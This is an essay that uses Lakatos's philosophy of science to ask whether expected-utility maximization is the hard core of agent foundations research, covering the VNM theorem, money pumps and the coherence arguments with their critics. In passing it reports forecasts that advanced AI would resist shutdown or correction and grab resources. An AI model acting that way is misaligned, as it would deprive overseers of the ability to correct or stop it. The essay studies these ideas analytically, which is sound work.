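# Is expected-utility maximization the hard core of agent foundations research?

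## Hard cores, agent foundations and expected utility

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced artificial intelligence do what people want. Its researchers look for a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that form beliefs about the world and act in it. They hope to find this theory before anyone builds an agent more capable than its makers. The work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and draws on decision theory, probability theory and mathematical logic. Much of the work includes the idea from decision theory that an ideal agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

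If expected-utility maximization turns out to be a poor guide to advanced AI, agent foundations might lose its subject, or it might lose one convenient assumption and continue without it. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) had a term that helps distinguish these cases. He used "hard core" for the commitments that members of a research programme decide not to give up when their predictions fail.

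### Lakatos's research programmes

Karl Popper, Lakatos's senior colleague at the London School of Economics, held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters can specify in advance an observation that would refute it. Lakatos thought scientists seldom work this way. In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, he said that scientists "have thick skins" and that when facts contradict a theory, they either invent a rescue hypothesis or call the problem an anomaly and work on something else.

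Lakatos therefore appraised whole research programmes. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions while their other assumptions change. In Newton's programme, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The other assumptions form a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, for example about the masses and positions of the planets or how the atmosphere bends their light.

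Newton's laws predict nothing about the night sky until an astronomer adds the masses and positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that if the prediction fails, logic shows only that the laws and the auxiliary hypotheses cannot all be true, not which of them to blame. Lakatos's "negative heuristic" is the rule that members of the programme blame the auxiliary hypotheses, which form the belt. His "positive heuristic" is a partly worked-out plan for which changes to try.

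The standard example is the planet Uranus. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that it was straying from its computed path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's laws and changed the list of planets, proposing that an unseen one farther out was pulling Uranus off course. Le Verrier calculated its position, and in September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune within a degree of it. The encyclopedia entry *Lakatos, Imre (1922–1974)* compares this with Gosse's defence of creationism, which was that God had made the fossils as part of the original creation. Both moves save a hard core, but the Newtonian one also predicted something new that anyone with a good telescope could check, while Gosse's allowed no independent test.

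That contrast is Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes. A programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and observation confirms some of them; it is degenerating if they only accommodate facts already known. Lakatos did not require success at every step. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit Newton's laws, astronomers tried the same manoeuvre, but nobody ever found the extra planet. They still kept Newton's laws for decades, rightly in Lakatos's view, until Einstein's theory accounted for the discrepancy.

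He left no checklist for finding a programme's hard core, but four tests follow from his account.

1. Everyone in the programme shares it. The successive theories differ in their auxiliary hypotheses and agree on the core.
2. Members blame failures on something else, as Le Verrier blamed the list of planets.
3. It generates the programme's problems. The orbit of Uranus was a puzzle only for people who expected it to obey Newton's laws.
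4. To drop it is to leave. A physicist who gives up Newton's law of gravitation for Einstein's theory has changed programmes.

Test 3 is the loosest of these. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, the main statement of his view, Lakatos (1978) wrote that the positive heuristic determines which problems scientists choose, and he advised keeping it separate from the core. His example was the order of Newton's work. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun. A fixed sun violates his third law, so he let both bodies circle their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, and let the balls spin and pull on one another. Observations prompted hardly any of these changes. Some of the problems came from the laws and the rest from a plan for increasingly realistic models, so an idea might pass test 3 and still belong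 to the plan rather than the core.

Lakatos also warned in a footnote that a hard core develops slowly, by trial and error. A young programme may therefore not have one yet. He also knew how easily philosophers make history neater than it was. He described the chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that atomic weights are whole numbers, as well aware of the anomalies, but admitted in another footnote that the historical Prout denied there were any. Lakatos wanted historians to write such a "rational reconstruction" first and then compare it with what people actually did. A hard core for agent foundations would also be a rational reconstruction, and could be checked against what its researchers actually did.

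### The agent foundations agenda

The name "agent foundations" comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014). They worried that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable agent would by default compete with people for them and resist attempts to correct it. This led them to three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making the agent cooperate while its programmers fix their mistakes.

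Most of the agenda concerns the reliable pursuit of goals, which Soares and Fallenstein split into four topics:

- realistic world-models, the study of agents that learn and act while being part of the physical world;
- decision theory, the study of idealized procedures for making decisions;
- logical uncertainty, the study of good reasoning by agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know;
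- Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself.

Two further topics, error tolerance and value specification, cover the other challenges.

To explain why theory should come first, Soares and Fallenstein pointed to an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. An evolutionary algorithm had the task of producing an oscillator, and it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Search processes find solutions that nobody had in mind, and with a superhuman agent nobody could rely on testing to catch them all. Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model of a better approach. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too big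 to search, but Shannon's description specified what a practical program has to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for general intelligence.

They wrote that the task of an intelligent agent looks easy to formalize: one expresses some preferences as a utility function and scores a design by the expected utility of running it. But this does not specify which possible worlds to consider, how probable each one is, or how to score a given world. Ray Solomonoff had filled these gaps in the 1960s for a machine that only predicts. The machine considers all worlds that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and is scored on its guesses of the next bit of its input. Marcus Hutter extended the scheme to AIXI, an idealized agent that also acts and tries to maximize a reward.

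Both schemes place the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by an input and output channel. A real AI system is a process inside the world it is modelling, so Soares and Fallenstein asked what should replace Solomonoff's set of worlds when every world in the set has to contain the agent. They also argued that an agent that maximizes a reward defined on its own observations does best by seizing control of those observations. The score should therefore depend on the world itself, which means finding the things it scores in the agent's model of the world. If the goal is to make diamond, described as an arrangement of atoms, and the model is a program that simulates quantum physics, scoring requires knowing which parts of the program represent atoms.

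These questions arise from trying to complete the expected-utility recipe, which gives expected utility some support on test 3. The support is limited because Soares and Fallenstein also filtered their problems on practical grounds. They kept problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system.

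The field's vocabulary has since changed. Issawiki's *Agent foundations* notes that the term originally covered the entire agenda and that some people now seem to use it only for the four topics on reliable agents. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, regrouped the problems under the title "embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, and it or others can alter its parts. Their four headings were decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (how an agent can trust a successor or helper more capable than itself) and subsystem alignment (how to keep an agent's parts from working against the whole). Subsystem alignment was the main addition to the older list.

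MIRI says it made agent foundations a primary focus from 2013, put most of its effort into more engineering-heavy directions between 2017 and 2020, and later turned to policy and communications. It had begun to scale back alignment research by 2021, and MIRI (2024) explained that this research, both its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". In June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month because Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected its kind of work to give significant results in time. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he was out of a job. MIRI did not report that any assumption about agents had failed, so the closure provides little evidence about which assumptions are core.

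The work continues on a small scale. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Alex Altair, Thane Ruthenis, Alfred Harwood and a few others under agent foundations. It lists some closely related work under separate headings. Demski also works on "tiling agents", systems that can modify themselves without losing their goals. John Wentworth and David Lorell study "natural abstractions", a theory of how minds form concepts and how one mind's concepts translate into another's. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems. The review estimates that the equivalent of three full-time researchers work on it.

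Much of this community now meets through Iliad, an organization that runs conferences on the mathematics of alignment. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited about 35 people to the third conference devoted to agent foundations, at Carnegie Mellon University on March 2–6, 2026. Iliad listed decision theory, learning theory, causality and bounded optimality among the topics. It expected 150 to 200 people at a broader meeting in Berkeley in August, which would cover agent foundations among other subjects.

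It is unclear whether agent foundations is a research programme in Lakatos's sense. Altair's *Agent foundations* describes an attempt to understand a real phenomenon, agents, by methods that are "almost exclusively mathematical". Another essay, also called *Agent Foundations*, responds to his post and concludes from the discussion under it that people have not settled what the field is. *My research agenda in agent foundations* repeats a common description of AI alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", a term derived from the work of Lakatos's rival Thomas Kuhn. This fits Lakatos's footnote about cores that are still forming. It also makes test 1 awkward to apply, because one has to know who is in the programme before asking what they all share.

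A programme that mostly proves theorems cannot show its worth by predicting novel facts. Lakatos had faced this difficulty with Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Carnap set out to show how evidence partially confirms scientific theories. Each problem he solved produced smaller ones, and he ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called such a shift degenerating when the only problems people still solve are ones they created along the way, and these are less interesting than the original problem. That standard suits agent foundations better than the one about novel facts, at least for the parts that make no predictions.

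### Expected utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A person might assign utility 10 to winning £100, utility 7 to winning £45 and utility 0 to winning nothing. A coin toss for £100 then has expected utility (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. A certain £45 has expected utility 7, so this person takes the £45, although the coin toss pays £50 on average. They would be indifferent if the chance of winning £100 were 0.7, and would prefer the gamble if it were higher. Maximizing expected utility is therefore different from maximizing expected money, and a person can do it while being as cautious about money as they like.

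In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover an agent's utilities from its preferences alone. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The notation L ≽ M means that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N yields L with probability p and N otherwise. Their theorem assumes four conditions, called the VNM axioms.

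| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all L and M: L ≽ M or M ≽ L | The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good. |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Its preferences never run in a circle. |
| Independence | For all L, M, N and 0 < p ≤ 1: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which is better. |
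| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p between 0 and 1 | Some gamble between the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the middle one. |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x),

where the sums run over all outcomes x, and L(x) is the probability that L gives to x. Each sum is an expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit: if u works, so does any au + b with a greater than 0, and nothing else does. Doubling the utilities in the example and adding 1 gives 21, 15 and 1, and the person still switches to the gamble at 0.7.

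In outline, the proof gives the best outcome (£100) utility 1 and the worst (nothing) utility 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between a certain £45 and some chance of winning £100, here 0.7. The proof defines this chance as the utility of £45. By independence, the agent is also indifferent to replacing £45 with a 0.7 chance of £100 in any lottery. Replacing every outcome in this way reduces each lottery to a single chance of winning £100. For instance, an even chance of £45 or nothing becomes a 0.35 chance of £100. This single chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers lotteries in which it is larger.

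Decision theorists call this a representation theorem because it proves that preferences satisfying the axioms can be described as maximizing some expected utility. The agent need not calculate anything, and the utility function can favour any outcomes. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it gives no guidance on how to form beliefs. Most importantly, it does not show that any agent satisfies the axioms, or that any agent should. The case that agents should satisfy them rests on separate arguments. In the best known of these, decision theorists try to show that an agent that violates the axioms will accept a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

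People do violate the axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais posed a pair of choices, now usually stated in dollars. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. Replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options of the first choice gives the second choice, and the independence axiom implies that this replacement should not change which option a person prefers.

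### What it would mean for expected utility to be irrefutable

Allais's result counts against the claim that humans maximize expected utility, but it doesn't refute three other claims. The normative claim is that ideal agents maximize expected utility. Someone can hold it and regard the people in Allais's example as making a mistake. The predictive claim about AI is that advanced systems will behave as expected-utility maximizers. This could be true even if humans never do, and it could be false even if the normative claim is true. The modelling claim is that it is useful to study agents as if they maximized expected utility. A researcher can accept this without believing the normative or predictive claim.

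The modelling claim has a precedent in Newton's work. Newton modelled the solar system as a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed sun, though he knew the real one was very different. Lakatos used the word "model" only for constructions like this, which scientists expect to replace and more or less know how to replace. If agent foundations researchers use expected utility only as a model in this sense, it belongs to the protective belt, and they will drop it when they find something better. A hard core would have to be a claim they are committed to, either the normative one or the predictive one.

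People use "irrefutable" to mean quite different things, and each meaning applies to something closely related to expected utility. The argument that expected-utility theory is the natural candidate for the hard core because nobody can refute it is therefore ambiguous.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem, so no AI system's behavior can refute it. If a system fails to maximize expected utility, its preferences break one of the axioms or it has no settled preferences, and the proof still holds. For the same reason, the theorem alone supports no forecast about any AI system.

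A claim can also be irrefutable because it rules nothing out. If we can choose a utility function after watching a system behave, and can define it over complete histories of the world, we can assign 1 to the history that took place and 0 to all others. Any system then counts as maximizing utility, even a falling stone. A research programme cannot be based on this trick, but how much of the predictive claim remains in spite of it is a serious question in the debate over expected utility.

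Lakatos used "irrefutable" in a different sense. The proponents of a hard core decide to let observations count against the auxiliary hypotheses and not against the core. Newton's law of gravitation was irrefutable in this sense, although it is not a theorem and had enough content for Le Verrier to use it to find a planet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a hard core is often unfalsifiable in a second sense, because it has no observable consequences on its own. Such a core differs from an empty claim because it can exclude observations once one adds auxiliary hypotheses. Newton's laws, together with the masses and positions of the planets, exclude nearly every path that a planet might take. The claim that a system maximizes some utility function, with no limit on the function, excludes nothing however many facts one adds to it.

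A hard core in Lakatos's sense can therefore turn out to be false, and he insisted that scientists may have to abandon it once the programme stops predicting anything new. A theorem does not carry that risk, so the proof alone cannot show that expected utility is the hard core of agent foundations. To show that, one would have to examine how researchers responded when they ran into problems with expected utility.

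## The view that expected utility is the core

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves open whether any agent satisfies their axioms. To use it to forecast how advanced AI will behave, we need a reason to expect machines to end up obeying the axioms. The usual reason given is that a machine that disobeys them will lose resources. AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the version most alignment researchers know.

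### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

Omohundro thought the traditional argument for the axioms was weak when applied to machines. Von Neumann and his successors started from axioms they thought a rational person has to accept. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) pointed out that an AI system with a complicated history need not obey any such axioms. He thought a much stronger argument was to show that the system loses something by violating them.

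He therefore rebuilt the theory around vulnerabilities, his term for anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. He meant the physical resources of space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do work. Nearly every goal requires them, so waste sets a system back whether it was built to promote world peace or to make money.

Some vulnerabilities arise even when every outcome is certain. Omohundro imagined an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It drives around the bay forever and gains nothing. Other vulnerabilities arise when the agent bets, either at known odds, as in roulette, or on its own estimates, as at a horse race. It may then willingly accept a "Dutch bet", a set of wagers that loses money whatever happens. Omohundro's theorem is that a system with none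 of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer.

The horse race example goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which treats the probabilities as given. In a second talk that autumn, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) credited the extension to Leonard Savage, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. In their version, the agent's choices reveal subjective probabilities as well as a utility function.

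Omohundro used a story about a bird to explain why a system would get rid of its vulnerabilities. When Omohundro was younger, a male bird mistook its reflection in the family car's shiny bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If such bumpers had been common while the species was evolving, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. Natural selection removes only the irrationalities that harm animals in situations they actually meet.

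Markets have the same limitation, because competitors exploit only the weaknesses they have found. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, contrasted both with an AI system that can inspect and rewrite itself. Such a system has a reason to repair every weakness it can foresee, including those nobody has exploited yet, provided the repair doesn't take too many resources. He thought this held whether its designers started with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) describes such systems as converging on a single architecture, the one in von Neumann's work on economics.

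This also gave Omohundro an answer to Allais. He agreed that the rational agent of economics describes people badly, but predicted that it would describe AI systems much better because they, unlike people, can rewrite themselves. He also predicted how machines that nobody had built would behave. A robot that maximizes the number of chess games it wins, for example, will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and will try to acquire more resources, because they help it win. Alignment researchers took an interest in a theorem from economics because of forecasts like these.

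### A money pump, with the pennies counted

Philosophers usually use the example of a trader instead of Omohundro's driver. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and that it will pay a penny to exchange any fruit for one it prefers. It begins with an apple and ten pennies.

| Trade | Fruit held afterwards | Pennies left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 10 |
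| Apple and a penny for a cherry | Cherry | 9 |
| Cherry and a penny for a banana | Banana | 8 |
| Banana and a penny for an apple | Apple | 7 |

The agent now has its original fruit and three fewer pennies. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can begin again. After a second round the agent has four pennies, and after a third it has one, which it spends on a cherry.

If the agent had refused the first three trades, it would have had the same apple and all ten pennies. Its strategy is "dominated", meaning that it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. No utility function can describe the agent either, because the function would have to satisfy u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple), which would make u(apple) greater than itself.

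The trader can guarantee that the agent loses without charging for every swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) makes the first two swaps free and charges a small price for the last. The penny can also stand for anything else the agent values, such as the time it spends trading. The money pump does not determine which fruit the agent should like. Three fruits have six possible strict rankings, and an agent with any of them is safe from this trader.

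### Many theorems, one structure

An agent with no circular preferences may still be far from maximizing expected utility. For example, it may rank different fruits consistently but handle quantities or risks in a way that wastes fruit. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) works through several such cases and tries to show that each leads to a dominated strategy.

One concerns a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who buys the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved more lives for less money. Unless the administrator's choices fit a single price per life, such as $500,000, moving the money around can usually save more people. The exceptions involve options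 too large for what remains of the budget. The administrator need not have any price in mind. The same reasoning applies to someone who values several things, except that the rearrangement then gives them more of one thing and no less of any other.

The next case is a person whose probabilities don't add up to 1. Suppose they give a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone offers them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 1.04 apples, so they accept and are certain to lose a fifth of an apple. If their probabilities total 0.9 instead, they value a guaranteed 1.1 apples at only 0.99, so they refuse to trade one apple for it and miss a certain gain of a tenth of an apple.

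Yudkowsky also builds a money pump for a simplified version of Allais's experiment. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that ends the game with nothing half the time. In the money pump, a switch selects either the certain million (A) or the gamble (B). It starts at A, before the coin is tossed.

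Before the coin toss, the player chooses between a 50% chance of $1 million (A) and a 45% chance of $5 million (B), and pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin ends the game, the penny is wasted. If the game continues, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Because these preferences violate the independence axiom, the player ends up worse off in both cases than if they had left the switch alone.

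Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that mathematicians would not count any of these examples as proofs, and he admitted to knowing less than 5% of the variants of the real theorems. He thought the most important of those theorems was Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In Yudkowsky's summary, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or is dominated by a strategy that does.

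His case for expected utility rests on the number of such results. He described them as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure" and wrote that no rival theory has anything comparable. He thought there was "pretty much one obvious candidate" for how a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence will look to us, at least approximately.

The number of theorems matters less if they depend on the same assumptions. If several of them assume, for instance, that the agent can compare any two options, then none of those theorems applies to an agent that can't. On the defenders' side, a reader who nominated Yudkowsky's essay for an annual review, calling it the canonical reference, fairly complained that most critics know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, object that its assumptions are too strong, and never consider the other theorems.

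### The coherence argument, premise by premise

The talks and the essay leave some steps unstated. Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Capable agents avoid dominated strategies.
2. Advanced AI systems will be capable agents.
3. So advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies.
4. An agent that violates any of the VNM axioms will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy.
5. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the VNM axioms.
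6. Any agent that satisfies the VNM axioms behaves as if it maximizes expected utility.
7. So advanced AI systems will look like expected-utility maximizers.

The philosopher Adam Bales gives a similar reconstruction of the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He credits Omohundro and Yudkowsky with inspiring his reconstruction, notes that Yudkowsky's own view is more nuanced, and concludes that the argument fails as it stands.

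Premise 6 is the representation theorem, and nobody disputes it. Premise 4, that violating an axiom leads to a dominated strategy, needs a separate money pump for each axiom. According to Bales, philosophers have found money pumps for transitivity, independence and completeness but not for continuity. For example, an agent might violate continuity by refusing any gamble that could end in some bad outcome, however unlikely. It will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of that outcome, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be too cautious, but the penny buys something the agent values, so the agent does not suffer a guaranteed loss. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) goes further and denies that any theorem establishes premise 4.

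Premise 1, that capable agents avoid dominated strategies, turns the mathematics into a prediction. Thornley observes that philosophers use money pumps to argue that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, while people in AI safety use them to argue that advanced agents will satisfy it. A money pump cannot take us from the first claim, which is normative, to the second, which is predictive, because it shows only that a loss is possible. The essay *AI prediction case study 5* makes this objection to Omohundro, arguing that proving an agent is exploitable does not directly imply that it will be driven to change.

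Two arguments still support premise 1. Omohundro argues that a system able to rewrite itself will find and fix its own weaknesses. Bales describes an argument that doesn't depend on self-improvement, which is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and a system that anyone can drain of money is not very competent. Both are reasonable guesses about engineering, but neither is close to a theorem. A reply in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* explains that a proof that powerful agents maximize expected utility would first need a mathematical definition of "powerful agent", and nobody has a satisfactory one.

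The word "look" in the conclusion is deliberate. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation for any real machine, so advanced AI systems will presumably follow some dominated strategies. Yudkowsky replies that people may be unable to tell. If a machine is much better than we are at noticing waste, any that remains will be too subtle for us to spot, and the machine will seem to us to have consistent preferences. This makes the conclusion easier to defend, but it also makes it depend on the observers as well as the machine, and it would be false of a system whose mistakes people could still see.

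### Expected utility as a deep theory

In 2021 Yudkowsky defended expected utility in a long text conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who doubted that the theory could support such confident forecasts. Ngo began by asking what things a utility function is defined over, in a human for instance. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo might need to do some exercises first. In each one, someone would show Ngo an agent whose choices supposedly could not fit expected utility, and he would work out how to pump money from it. After a few dozen of these, Yudkowsky said, Ngo would see what the concept means.

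Yudkowsky treated expected utility as a pattern that a trained observer finds in nearly all purposeful behaviour, whether or not the agent is aware of it. In his view, an agent steers through possible futures, gives some more weight than others, and spends its resources accordingly. He even thought that probability comes from utility in this sense, since an agent that does not weigh possible futures by some quantity will lose money. Ngo raised an apparent exception, the instinct not to kill, which people do not experience as a means to anything. Yudkowsky replied that this instinct is still part of people's goal-seeking, which they understand imperfectly.

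Yudkowsky pointed to the Apollo programme as evidence, since natural selection shaped humans to survive on the savanna and they also went to the moon. He took this to show that the structure behind human planning is simple and works far outside the conditions that produced it. Ngo wanted correct predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky admitted these were scarce and said the theory's deep predictions mostly match things people already know.

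Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, who had met students who could recite a law about light reflected from "a medium with an index" but didn't realize that they could see it at work by looking at water. "Just look at the water", Yudkowsky told Ngo, pointing out that people want things, want some more than others, and expect their actions to have effects. He asked whether numbers or addition count as deep theories. Ngo said that they do, and that they had earned that status by making successful new predictions, but he remained unsure whether expected utility was deep or shallow.

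As Yudkowsky simplifies his theory in this defence, it becomes harder to refute, partly because it rules out less. People do want some things more than others and consider what is likely, but this claim is much weaker than the VNM axioms. It is equally compatible with theories on which people overweight small probabilities or pay extra for certainty. Although the moon landings are good evidence of human planning, they give little support to the independence axiom, which many of the planners would presumably have violated in Allais's experiments.

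Yudkowsky did not claim to be as certain of this as he was of physics. If the subject were thermodynamics, he said, he would simply tell people, without debate, that they cannot build a perpetual-motion machine. On AI, he was willing to say how things looked and to watch for a "miracle". When Ngo summarized Yudkowsky's older arguments about self-improving AI, Yudkowsky complained that people often mistake the point he has to argue longest for the centre of his thinking. Calling expected utility the core of his programme risks the same mistake.

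### Loosemore's charge

The bluntest statement that expected utility is MIRI's core belief came from an opponent, Richard Loosemore, a researcher in AI and cognitive psychology. In a discussion about whether the brain is a universal learning machine on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate happens, he wrote that Yudkowsky and nearly everyone at MIRI think AI has to be about the mathematics of AI, and that without utility functions their whole approach collapses "like a house of cards". He concluded that utility functions were a core belief, one "not allowed to be false", and that anyone who doubted them would meet personal attacks instead of arguments.

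Loosemore called this a clash of paradigms and named Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who denied that science has any single method. He did not mention Lakatos. Loosemore was accusing MIRI of dogmatism, but on Lakatos's account every research programme protects its core, so Loosemore could be right about how MIRI behaved without having found anything wrong with its research.

Loosemore's evidence was mostly personal. He recalled that people from MIRI had laughed loudly during his talk at a 2006 workshop, and he quoted a curt email in which Yudkowsky dismissed talk of paradigms as an excuse. Another participant attributed the laughter instead to the claim in Loosemore's paper that intelligence was too complex to understand. The anecdotes show that the two sides disliked each other, but not how MIRI would have responded to a good argument against utility functions.

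The most careful reply came from a participant who thought Loosemore had misread MIRI's interest in mathematics. The participant argued that someone can want a mathematical theory because they believe that people will build very capable AI by entirely unmathematical methods and that this would probably end in disaster. Mathematical tools are the "least-useless" ones available for gaining high confidence that a rapidly self-improving system will not cause a catastrophe. On this account, utility functions are a sensible place to begin. Computer scientists have learned a great deal about real machines by studying imaginary ones with unlimited memory, and ideal agents might be useful in the same way. This is the modelling claim, and an assumption that researchers use as a model in this way belongs to the protective belt.

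Others in the thread were less satisfied. One argued that a real AI system will fall short of ideal rationality, and that how it falls short may determine whether it is dangerous. Another suspected that people defend the claim that every agent has a utility function by using the term very broadly, then draw conclusions about danger that require a narrow meaning, such as a fixed goal explicitly written into the machine. If so, the claim might survive criticism because its meaning shifts, without anyone deciding to protect it.

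### Expected utility and the four tests

Everyone in a programme should share its core, and expected utility meets this test fairly well. It appears in Omohundro's talks, in Yudkowsky's essay and in the recipe that Soares and Fallenstein set out to complete, and Thornley collected passages from a range of writers who assert some version of the coherence argument. But agreement is far from complete. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists fifteen posts, with Yudkowsky's essay first, and several of the others attack the argument.

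Judged by whether expected utility generates the programme's problems, the view has the same partial support here as in the MIRI agenda. Omohundro's work also raises the question of how a system that rewrites itself can keep its goals intact, but a researcher could ask that too while using expected utility only as a first model.

If expected utility is the hard core, researchers who drop it have left the programme. The only support for the claim that they have comes from Loosemore, an outsider with a grievance. One reply to him pointed out that Soares, by then MIRI's director, had publicly discussed reasons for moving beyond utility functions.

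The case for expected utility as the core looks strongest on the test of whether its defenders blame failures on something else. When people violate the axioms, Omohundro blames evolution and Yudkowsky blames poor self-understanding, and when machines fall short, limited computing power is blamed. A defender replying in *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment* wrote that objections based on the best current models "miss the point", because the argument concerns a different type of system. Le Verrier protected Newton's laws in much the same way. Yet the defender called those systems "generally intelligent world-optimizing agents", and someone could fear such agents without believing that they maximize expected utility.

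## The view that the core is the danger of strong optimization

A researcher who gives up the VNM axioms can still hold the weaker claim that any process that strongly steers the world towards a narrow set of outcomes is dangerous unless those outcomes are the right ones. On this view, that is the claim agent foundations cannot give up, and an expected-utility maximizer is only a convenient model of such a process, as a single point-like planet was of the solar system.

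A group working on agent foundations comes close to this position on its research page *Defining optimization*. The group traces the danger of powerful AI to how strongly it can optimize the world around it, and lists finding a formal definition of optimization among its core research problems. Two of the best-known definitions disagree even about whether a ball rolling downhill is optimizing, although people tend to think they know optimization when they see it.

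### Optimization in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measured optimization by the size of the target an agent hits. One ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, counts those at least as good as the outcome it reached, and compares this with the total:

bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. One in a million is about 20 bits, and each further bit halves the fraction. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because these fractions are usually tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

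The measure assumes much less than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It uses a ranking of outcomes and ignores preferences between lotteries, so it doesn't need the independence or continuity axioms. A person who violates independence, as most people do in Allais's experiment, can still score many bits.

Measuring optimization in bits does require a baseline, and the number of bits depends on which baseline is chosen. Counting outcomes assumes they are all equally likely when nobody is optimizing, which is seldom true. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposed measures, therefore uses a "default distribution" as its baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action.

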